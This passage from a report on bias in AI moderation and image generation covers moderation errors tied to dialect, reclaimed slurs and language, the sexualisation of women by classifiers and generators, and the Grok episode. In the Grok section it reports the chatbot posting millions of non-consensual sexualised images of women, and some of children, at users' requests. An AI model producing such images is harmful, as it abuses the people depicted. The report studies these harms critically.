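Some of the article's other percentages also don't fit its description. It states that 6.84% of the 59 systems with gender bias were derogatory or erased people's identities, and that 3.42% created health hazards. The closest possible figures for 59 systems are 6.78% (four systems) and 3.39% (two systems). All the article's percentages for types of harm fit a total of 117, so they may come from a different set of systems.

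## How moderation systems treat the groups they should protect

A biased moderation system can harm a group by removing its members' harmless posts or by leaving up abuse aimed at the group. The role of training data is easier to study in moderation than in hiring or face recognition, because several widely used hate-speech datasets are public.

### From a sample of posts to a removal

Developers build hate-speech classifiers much like the toxicity classifiers that filter training text. They collect posts, pay people to label them and train a model on the labels. They train nudity classifiers on labelled pictures. If a new post scores above a threshold, the platform deletes it, restricts it to adults, stops recommending it or sends it to a person for review.

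Bias can enter at every step, starting with how posts are collected. Hate speech is rare in a random sample of posts, so developers search for it. One standard dataset of about 25,000 tweets began with a search for 1,000 terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate-speech vocabulary. A search like that will find many tweets in which Black users say a reclaimed slur to each other, and few that express contempt in polite language. Some samples are also narrow. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets in another well-known dataset.

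The annotators usually see only the text of a post. Many work through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak African American Language (AAL) are over-represented there. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 study which found that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call AAL toxic. Labels from the same annotator can therefore train a model both to miss anti-Black abuse and to flag posts written in AAL.

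A moderation model learns whatever patterns predict the labels in its training data. In HateXplain, a public dataset of short posts, 85% of the sentences containing certain neutral words for minority groups were labelled as hate speech. A model trained on such data could easily learn to treat the words themselves as signs of hate speech.

### Dialect and false positives

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) present the best-known evidence on dialect in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They trained one classifier on the Hatebase-derived tweets and another on a separate set of 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The table shows the first classifier's errors.

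| Error | AAL | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Called a non-offensive tweet offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Passed an offensive or hateful tweet as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The second classifier wrongly labeled 26.0% of tweets in African American Language (AAL) as abusive, and 4.5% of tweets in white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found bias in the same direction with all five Twitter datasets they tested in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*.

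Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem, because the first classifier was right on 94.3% of AAL tweets and only 87.5% of the others. It could be that accurate on AAL tweets while wrongly flagging 46.3% of the harmless ones only if annotators had labeled at least 87% of the AAL tweets in the test data offensive, which left few harmless ones to misclassify.

That also means the 46.3% does not describe ordinary tweets by Black users. To test ordinary tweets, Sap and colleagues ran the classifier on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race. On average, it gave tweets by African American participants a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white participants. This gap is much smaller, but it would still affect many people on a large platform.

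To find out whether the labels were part of the cause, the team asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said 42.5% of the AAL tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for those told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider race. The labels therefore depended partly on what workers knew about the author. The experiment can't establish which labels were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

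### How one threshold can fail a group twice

Suppose a platform removes every post that scores above 0.7. Members of group A often use a reclaimed slur among themselves, and much of the abuse they receive is politely worded. Members of group B rarely use slurs, but their abusers usually do. For each group, the platform receives 1,000 harmless posts by members and 100 abusive posts aimed at them.

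In group A, 200 of the 1,000 harmless posts score above 0.7, so the false-positive rate is 20%. Of the 100 abusive posts, 40 score above 0.7, so the false-negative rate, the share of abuse that stays up, is 60%. In group B, 20 harmless posts and 90 abusive ones score above 0.7, so the false-positive rate is 2% and the false-negative rate is 10%. The table also shows the rates at two other thresholds.

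| Threshold | A: harmless posts removed | A: abuse left up | B: harmless posts removed | B: abuse left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 40% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 60% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 85% | 1% | 30% |

Changing the threshold reduces one harm only by increasing the other. A separate threshold for group A wouldn't help much either, because none of these settings gives group A service close to group B's. The model has to become better at distinguishing group A's harmless posts from the abuse. The platform may not notice the problem if it looks only at overall rates. If group A accounts for a tenth of both kinds of post, those rates are 3.8% and 15% at a threshold of 0.7.

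Real services rely on vocabulary in a similar way. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services on ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of mostly implicit hate, and on HateXplain, where the hate is more explicit.

| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
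| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Perspective, a free service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen but flagged 42% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. (OpenAI's 33.2% may be a misprint, since its reported accuracy on ToxiGen implies about 54%.) Both datasets contain unusually difficult examples, so these rates would be lower on ordinary posts. The researchers also replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities, leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. Using "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average.

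Most studies measure only one of the two failures. Sabadin and colleagues point out that the evidence on dialect comes mainly from varieties of English, while the evidence on missed abuse comes mainly from languages with little training data. This makes it less certain that both failures usually affect the same people.

### Reclaimed slurs

Work on reclaimed slurs comes closer to measuring both failures for one group. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) made 109 templates from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and inserted eight LGBTQ+ slurs into them. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether the posts would be harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and if the author didn't. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful from an insider and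 82.4% from an outsider.

Only 18% of the insider posts that GPT-3.5 flagged were harmful by the annotators' standard. GPT-3.5 also missed 36% of the harmful outsider posts, and two older toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, missed more than half. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models were given only the text, and the correct label often depended on who wrote it. But telling GPT-3.5 that the author was an insider raised its F1 score (which combines the share of flagged posts that are harmful with the share of harmful posts flagged) only from about 0.30 to 0.39. Adding four worked examples raised it to 0.47.

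Dorn and colleagues report the worst results for posts whose wording made clear that the author was an insider, with no model scoring an F1 above 0.24. However, the published figures imply that only about 15 of these 464 posts were harmful, and F1 tends to be low when harmful posts are so rare. They also imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts in this set, compared with about 80% of harmless insider posts overall, so it may have made some use of the wording.

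Members of a group often disagree about the slurs used against it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities labelled 300 posts, each containing a slur used against their own group. Their agreement never exceeded 0.33 on any question, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perspective still made some clear mistakes. It gave every post with the N-word a score of at least 0.40, including one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. Its scores for these posts were much closer to the share of annotators who would report them if the author were not Black (an average difference of 0.14) than to the share who would report them if the author were Black (0.42).

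Perspective is being retired, and platforms are turning to language models that receive the moderation policy as written instructions. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on the same 300 posts. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, were already old. Agreement with the annotators' majority verdict was low (Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30) and was lowest for the N-word.

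Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed. But the annotators themselves agreed no better than chance on which uses of the N-word were reclaimed, so even a good system could not have matched their majority reliably. The result for WildGuard, an open moderation model, is clearer because it flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. (Its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.)

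Changing a model's instructions doesn't necessarily improve its judgement. When the researchers told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the harm scores it assigned fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the new instruction worked partly like a higher threshold for flagging content and would let more abuse through.

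### Hate against women that models miss

More recent models do well on simpler sentences, but some still protect women less than other groups. Wang and Song (September 2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences. HateCheck includes 421 sentence templates that each have seven versions, differing only in the group named. All four models scored above 95% in balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones.

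Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed about 10% of the hateful sentences about women, compared with 1% to 2% of the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek Flash and smaller for the other two models. One sentence that Hy4 missed was "Women are just so sickening." In 22 of 30 templates where it failed on women but not on other groups, it described the sentence about women as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but described another version as an attack on a protected group. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the different verdicts on matching sentences are clear evidence of bias. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

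Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared when the wording was the same. Older classifiers often flagged a sentence because it named a minority, but these models seem mostly not to. However, HateCheck has been public since 2021, so it may have been in their training data, and real posts are messier than its test sentences.

### Pictures of women and "racy" scores

Image moderation is biased toward removing too much. The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023) tested image classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photographs of men and women. Besides detecting nudity, some of these tools rate how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is. Microsoft's tool gave two women in underwear a raciness score of 96% and two men in underwear 14%. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination as sexually explicit with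 82% confidence, and a picture of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence.

One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then tested Microsoft's tool on himself. Bare-chested in long trousers, he scored under 22%. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra and to 99% when the bra was only next to him. The tool was evidently reacting to the bra, regardless of who wore it or how much skin was visible.

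The effect of these scores on real posts is less clear. The photo of the women in underwear got eight views in an hour on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the photo of the men got 655. The gap is consistent with LinkedIn suppressing the photo of the women, but a single pair of posts could differ for other reasons, and LinkedIn didn't confirm that the score was responsible. Microsoft said its initial investigation did not suggest that false positives were more common for women. The Guardian published examples but no overall error rates, so its reporting doesn't settle the disagreement. A stronger test would compare many pairs of photos of women and men with the same pose, clothing and setting, and measure how often each tool wrongly flagged each group.

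Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told The Guardian that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures. This is a guess, and a skewed sample of pictures could have the same effect. The rules also differ by gender. Instagram allows men to show their nipples but requires women to cover theirs, so even a classifier that followed the rules perfectly would remove more pictures of women. Bec Wood, an Australian photographer whose subjects include breastfeeding and pregnancy, depends on Instagram for her business. She told the newspaper that she now hides nipples in her pictures for fear of losing her account.

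### Languages with little training data

Developers have far more labelled examples of abuse in English than in most other languages. Some newer models cover many languages (Alibaba reports 119 for Qwen3Guard), but much of the training data for such models is machine-translated from English. People also mix languages within a sentence or write one language in another's alphabet, and few datasets include such text.

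Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages. They used hateful sentences without slurs or profanity, and harmless sentences that resembled hate, such as posts that quote abuse to condemn it. The table shows some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and for PolyGuard, another multilingual moderation model.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
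|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both systems missed the most hate in Hindi, but an audit that counted only false positives would show them treating Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard's training data included both Arabic and Hindi, so adding a language to the training data does not guarantee good protection.

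Better models may also widen the gap between languages. The larger Qwen3Guard was much better than a smaller version at distinguishing hate from harmless sentences in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, and the models' developers designed them to check requests to chatbots, so the error rates would be different on a social network. Two of the three researchers work for a company that develops moderation systems.

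Weak moderation can do severe harm during a conflict. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which Amnesty International said that Meta's systems failed to respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its algorithms spread such posts further.

### Would human moderators do better?

The studies of annotators show that people are also biased, and they can't read everything. Perspective alone handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Reading each one for ten seconds would have taken about 174,000 people working eight hours a day without a break. The work can also damage moderators' mental health, and some earn as little as $1.80 an hour, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

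Few studies test people and machines on the same material. In the 11-language test, native-speaking annotators were reliably better than the software in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. (Three of the four exceptions were in French, where annotators had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.) In the study by Stranisci and colleagues, two students would have kept most of the sentences that filters and guardrails flagged. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites comparisons which found that people and language models are biased in different ways, with people's judgements depending on their background and group, and models' on their training. The annotators in these studies had time to think, so the results don't show how the software would compare with working moderators, who often have to decide quickly and follow a company's rules.

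Many platforms let software handle the clear cases and send posts near the threshold to human moderators. This saves labour, but it works only if the posts the software misjudges score near the threshold. If it gives a friendly use of a reclaimed slur a score of 0.95 and a politely worded insult 0.10, no moderator will see either post unless a user appeals or reports it.

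## Sexualised images and abuse of women online

Some moderation tools rate ordinary pictures of women as sexual, and some image generators produce sexual pictures of women in response to ordinary requests. In 2022, women who uploaded selfies to Lensa, a Prisma Labs app that made stylised portraits, received sexualised portraits they had not asked for. Prisma Labs responded that all genders face "sporadic sexualization", according to MIT Technology Review (2022).

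Three years later, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. Both tools produced sexualised pictures of women without their consent, but the causes were different. Lensa's users had not asked for anything sexual, so training data may explain much of what happened. Grok's users chose the women and typed the requests, and xAI, which makes Grok, had decided which requests the tool would carry out.

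### Sexual pictures that nobody asked for

In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine versions of CLIP, eight from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-400M. They collected 20 photographs of women and 20 of men for each of three professions (scientist, doctor and chief executive) from Google Images, leaving out any that were sexually suggestive. They then measured whether each photograph was closer to sexual descriptions or to descriptions of the job.

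Eight of the nine models associated the photographs of female chief executives with the sexual descriptions significantly more strongly than those of male chief executives. Seven models showed the same pattern for doctors and three for scientists. The team tested every model on the same 120 photographs, so an unusual feature of those photographs could have affected all the results.

Another test used a psychology database in which ten women show the same emotions twice, once wearing a shirt and once wearing a bra. A captioning program built on CLIP used words for emotions less than half as often when the women wore a bra. The database contains only white women. It has no male equivalent, so Wolfe and colleagues couldn't check whether CLIP would treat a shirtless man the same way.

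The paper's headline result comes from two image generators, VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers requested pictures of girls and boys aged 12 to 18, specifying only age and gender, and used an automatic classifier to count the sexualised ones. No researcher looked at the pictures of under-18s. The 73% in the abstract is VQGAN-CLIP's highest result, for girls of 17. Stable Diffusion's highest for girls was 42%, and neither generator exceeded 9% for boys at any age. Each percentage is based on 100 pictures, so the 42% has a margin of error of about ten points, much smaller than the gap between girls and boys.

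To check the classifier, two researchers also judged VQGAN-CLIP's pictures of 18-year-olds. The table shows the percentage that each judge considered sexualised.

| Judge | Women aged 18 | Men aged 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 47% | 3% |
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |

The classifier missed many pictures that people considered sexualised, so its other figures for VQGAN-CLIP may also be too low. The gap between women and men was wide in both the classifier's results and people's ratings.

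VQGAN-CLIP is long out of date. It repeatedly adjusts a picture to raise CLIP's score for how well it matches the text, so it probably exaggerates whatever CLIP associates with the words. Stable Diffusion's lower figure is a better guide to what ordinary users would have seen.

### Which women the models sexualise most

Early versions of Stable Diffusion responded to requests for a "Latina" with women in suggestive poses wearing little or no clothing. Their training data had the same association. Of the training images captioned "Latina", 20% had a pornographic term in the caption or web address, and LAION's own detector marked more than 30% as almost certainly unsafe. (Birhane and colleagues had found the same association in LAION-400M.)

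Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training data contained much less pornography, produced more innocuous pictures for the same prompt. This suggests that the training data mattered, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because Stability AI also changed other parts of the system between the two versions, including the model that processes prompts.

Reducing the pornography in the training data did not solve the problem. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) also examined version 2.1, which replaces a picture with a black square if a built-in filter classifies it as explicit. The probability of an explicit result was 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. These figures depend on the filter, and would exaggerate the gap if it flagged pictures of Venezuelan women more readily than similar pictures of other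 women. To separate the generator's bias from the filter's, people would have to rate the pictures before the filter blocks them.

Schramowski and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, noticed a similar bias in Stable Diffusion's pictures and then found it in the training data. For each country, they retrieved the 100 images in LAION-2B-en closest to a caption about bodies from that country. More than 90% of the images for Japan were explicit, compared with a global average of 22%, and Indonesia, Thailand and India were also among the five countries with the highest shares. The 90% figure covers only the closest matches, so it doesn't mean that most pictures of Japanese people in the dataset are explicit.

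#### Newer models

Newer image generators still sexualise women more than men. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues generated 13,200 pictures with each of two versions of Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and 3.5. The prompts asked for a front photo of a man or woman and usually mentioned a trait such as intelligence or happiness. In both versions, the researchers judged by eye that the women had more bare skin around the neck, shoulders and chest than the men, whatever the trait. An automatic detector also flagged pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men.

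They also compared pictures that specified no trait with pictures of "attractive" and "unattractive" people. In version 3.5, women with no specified trait were closer to the attractive women on both measures, while the results for men depended on the measure. Version 2.1 showed no consistent tendency for women. Doh and colleagues also found that people looked younger in the newer model's pictures. A generator that makes women attractive by default gives users a narrower range of women, though it isn't necessarily sexualising them.

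In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had women and non-binary social media users rate 1,200 generated pictures of men, women and non-binary people. The raters judged that 86.5% of the pictures showed people with lighter skin and that 22% contained explicit content. The non-binary people in the pictures looked younger and more sexualised than the men and women. Pictures based on supposedly unattractive features, such as a wide nose, were rated more explicit regardless of gender.

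Dinkar and colleagues emphasise that explicit pictures appeared despite training on safe-for-work images. However, they used two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Freepik's F-Lite, and only F-Lite was chosen for its safe-for-work training data, so the 22% should not be read as F-Lite's own rate. In addition, three quarters of the pictures were generated from descriptions written by a language model, which may have added suggestive details missing from the original request.

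#### Black girls shown as older

People tend to perceive Black girls as older, more sexual and more to blame for their actions than white girls of the same age, a bias researchers call adultification. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) tested whether AI models show a similar bias. They generated pictures of Black and white girls of stated ages, all in dresses, and asked 192 people to estimate each girl's age and rate how revealing her clothes were on a five-point scale.

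In pictures from Meta's generator, Black girls looked up to 2.2 years older than white girls, and their clothes were up to 0.27 points more revealing. With the Playground generator, the largest differences were 3.5 years and 0.77 points. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no consistent bias of this kind. Some requests contained loaded adjectives about the girls' looks, so the experiment measures the difference between races, not how often these models sexualise girls without such wording.

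Two of the four generators didn't show the bias, so training on pictures from the web doesn't inevitably produce it. Because the study compared finished products, it doesn't show whether the difference came from the data or from later training.

Castleman and Korolova found adultification in language models too. When they asked GPT-4o directly to rate girls on traits such as maturity and defiance, it rated Black girls lower than white girls. But the bias reappeared when the model invented profiles for two misbehaving pupils and had to suspend one and give the other detention. It suspended the girl with a name common among Black Americans 16 percentage points more often than the other girl, or in about 58% of cases if it always suspended exactly one. A developer who asked only for direct ratings could conclude that the model was biased in favour of Black girls.

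### What anatomical errors suggest about the data

In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) analysed pictures from ten popular versions of Stable Diffusion. Their study gives indirect evidence about the training data, which is unpublished for some of these versions. It can't show whether the models sexualise people unprompted, because the researchers explicitly requested nudity.

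The models drew women's bodies far more reliably than men's. They left out or cropped away the genitals in 54% of the pictures of naked men and 18% of those of naked women. In addition, 12% of the pictures of men had female anatomy, while none of the pictures of women had male anatomy. Schneider and Hagendorff infer that the training data contained many more pictures of naked women than of naked men, which is reasonable because image generators draw things badly when they have been trained on few examples. The pattern was strongest in two versions that other developers had adapted, so some of it may come from pictures added later rather than from LAION.

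White people made up 41% of the people in this study's sexual pictures and Black people only 8%. Schneider and Hagendorff's requests didn't mention race, so the models defaulted to the people most common in their training data. That would explain why these figures seem to conflict with the finding that Stable Diffusion sexualises Venezuelan and Indian women more than British ones.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures of white women, 5% of them sexual, and 500 pictures of Latina women, 30% of them sexual. That makes 500 sexual pictures of white women and 150 of Latina women. Because of this difference in representation, a model trained on the dataset will usually draw a white woman when asked for a naked woman of unspecified ethnicity. But the model can also learn a sexual association with the word "Latina", even in ordinary requests, because the pictures of Latina women are six times as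 likely to be sexual as those of white women.

Together, the studies make it likely that training data is a cause of unprompted sexualisation. The same groups are sexualised in the data and in the output, and the output changed after one developer removed much of the pornography from its training data. Confirming this would require training two otherwise identical generators, one with the sexual pictures of women and one without, which none of the studies did. Some of the bias may also arise after the initial training, because developers can adjust a generator using scoring models that give higher scores to sexualised pictures of women.

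Developers are also responsible for these choices. Ryan Steed, who has studied bias in image generators, told MIT Technology Review after the Lensa case, "Someone has to choose the training data." Someone also has to decide whether to do anything about the bias before releasing an app.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Grok has a public account on X. At the time, anyone could tag it in a reply and ask it to alter the photograph in someone else's post, and Grok would publicly reply with the result. Requests surged after 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns both Grok and X, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

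In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They used one model to find images of women and another to identify sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, made a separate estimate, detailed in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

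| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The two totals differ mainly because they cover different people. Almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. That is about 43% of everything Grok posted, close to the newspaper's 41%. The two groups used different methods but reached nearly the same figure for women, about 200,000 images a day.

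There is less agreement on what counts as sexualised. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total covers some pictures of ordinary beachwear. Such a picture is more objectionable if it was altered from a photograph the woman had posted of herself fully dressed. Neither estimate measured consent, and some users must have altered pictures of themselves or of invented characters.

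The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the count is small, sampling error alone could put the true total between about 19,000 and 28,000. The estimate is also uncertain because it is often hard to judge from a picture whether somebody is under 18.

#### Who made the requests, and who was in the pictures

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, analysed 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53% showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

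Much of this gender gap arose because users chose to depict women more often than men. Women appeared in about three quarters of the pictures that showed people. Bouchaud's percentages work out to minimal attire in roughly 60% of the pictures of women and 40% of the pictures of men. The figure for men is surprisingly high, perhaps because many users were copying Musk's joke. The women also looked younger, with a median apparent age of 22.5 compared with 31.5 for the men.

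Only 6% of the images showed public figures that the labelling model recognised, so most of the people were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. The requests came from 8,500 accounts, so they were not limited to a few obsessive users. Among requesters with a face in their profile picture, 83% appeared to be men, and an estimate based on first names was almost the same. However, fewer than a third of requesters had a usable picture, and a similar share had a usable name.

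Bouchaud also examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies, the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. A tool for altering photographs does most damage when people use it on other people's posts. However, the figure includes people who only asked Grok a question, so it doesn't measure how many pictures were non-consensual.

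#### After the restrictions

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. The following week it announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. On 13 and 14 January, the share of sampled images with people in minimal attire was below 10%, down from about half, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

Charging for the feature would reduce the number of images but not necessarily the share that were sexualised, so the drop in that share suggests that X had also changed what Grok would produce. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that it still made far more explicit pictures.

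### Training data or product decisions?

The number of sexualised pictures on X depended on how many pictures there were and what share of them were sexualised. The number of pictures rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next, and the sexualised share later fell to less than a fifth of its earlier level. New training data are very unlikely to explain either change, because both happened within days or weeks. Publicity, a free tool that posted its results in public, and weak restrictions explain the scale of the abuse much better.

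The model still learned to make these pictures from its training data. Removing sexual images from the dataset would probably make a generator worse at producing nudity, but many of Grok's pictures showed bikinis and underwear, which a model can learn to draw from holiday photographs and clothing adverts. The pictures were abusive because people made them of women who had not agreed to it, and filtering the training data cannot ensure that future users will have consent.

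Bias in the data could also have made the abuse worse. If Grok tends to sexualise women by default, it may have made some pictures more revealing than the user requested, or done so more often for women than for men. The published counts are based on the images alone, so they can't show how often this happened. An investigator with access to the requests could check by comparing them with the images.

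Grok probably increased the total amount of abuse, rather than just replacing other tools that abusers would have used if it had refused. Other tools did exist. Conger and colleagues cite research on one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. That figure is not directly comparable to Grok's 1.8 million images in nine days, since a video takes more work than a picture. But it is hard to believe that most of the people who typed a request into X in those nine days would otherwise have looked for a specialist forum.

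### What the abuse does to women

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) argue in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* that most harm from a generated likeness arises when somebody distributes it. The person who made the picture knows it is fake, but others may not. This would be a reason for platforms to focus on stopping such pictures from spreading, even if they can't stop people from making them.

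The argument is weaker for sexual images, which can humiliate the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake. Someone can also keep a picture private and use it as a threat. On X, Grok published each picture as it made it, usually in a reply the woman was likely to see, so a moderator had no time to step in before publication.

The representational harm of a sexualised image can lead to allocative harm when it affects the victim's work. Bariach and colleagues cite earlier research in which private individuals had trouble at work and in finding jobs after someone manipulated their likeness in a sexual way.

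Counts of images are a poor measure of how many women have experienced such abuse. UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, surveyed women in public life and found that nearly one in four had experienced AI-assisted violence. This category includes sexual images as well as other harassment and threats that attackers produce with AI.

The figure should not be applied to women in general, because women in public life are more visible than most and attract more abuse. Those who have been attacked may also be more willing to answer a survey about it, which could inflate the figure. The survey may also miss some abuse, because a woman may not know that a fake picture of her exists or that a chatbot wrote the threats she received. Surveys also can't establish that AI increased the total amount of violence, because some attackers would have used older methods without it.

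This abuse can also discourage women from speaking in public. A woman who expects a stranger to reply to her posts with a sexualised copy of her photograph has good reason to write less or avoid showing her face. A fall in the number of attacks is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean that platforms had become safer or that the women targeted had left. If many women withdrew, future web crawls would also contain less of their writing.

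### Racist images and the race of the victims

Generators produce racist pictures in the same two ways. When Schneider and Hagendorff requested violent scenes without mentioning race, about 25% of the people shown were Black, compared with 12% across all the pictures. Stable Diffusion 3, the newest of the ten models, did not show this bias in its pictures of gang violence, where fewer than 1% of the people were Black and 48% were white. A program assigned the racial labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference between models.

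Other racist pictures come from users who ask for them. Bouchaud found Nazi flags, SS insignia, pictures of Hitler and Islamic State propaganda among Grok's images. Some of the requests were so explicit that even a basic filter should have caught them. Bouchaud did not estimate how common such images were, so their frequency can't be compared with that of the sexualised ones.

Much less is known about the race of the women users targeted. Bouchaud recorded the apparent gender and age of the people in Grok's pictures but not their race, and the New York Times looked only for women and sexual content. The studies of unprompted sexualisation suggest that women of colour could be worse affected, because a generator might turn the same request into a more explicit picture of them. That is a hypothesis about the model, and it does not show which women abusers choose to target.

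Counting the victims by race would not be enough to show whether women of some races are targeted more than others. If 20% of the women in the pictures were Black, an investigator would still need to know what share of the women who post photographs on X are Black. The count would also depend on people or programs guessing race from pictures that Grok had altered. Asking victims directly would be more reliable if the survey were large enough to report results for each group.

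### Laws on sexual deepfakes in late 2026

The EU's ban on AI nudification tools, which digitally undress people in photographs, took effect at the start of December 2026. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

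The United Kingdom also places duties on platforms. In September 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation into Grok.

The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to deal with systemic risks. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of existing rules. In her view, the Act should already have helped prevent the abuse on X, and the investigation will test whether regulators can enforce it. If they fail in a case involving sexualised images of children, she doubts that they will succeed with more contested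 content.

Enforcement matters particularly for this kind of abuse because it happens quickly. Most of the images counted in the two estimates appeared within nine days, and a 48-hour removal deadline would have given other users time to copy many of them. Rules about what a tool may produce can prevent such images from being created, if companies follow them. These rules would still do little about unprompted sexualisation, because laws on intimate images generally protect identifiable people. A generator that adds nudity to an ordinary request for a doctor or a "Latina" usually depicts a woman who doesn't exist.

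## Reducing bias by changing the data

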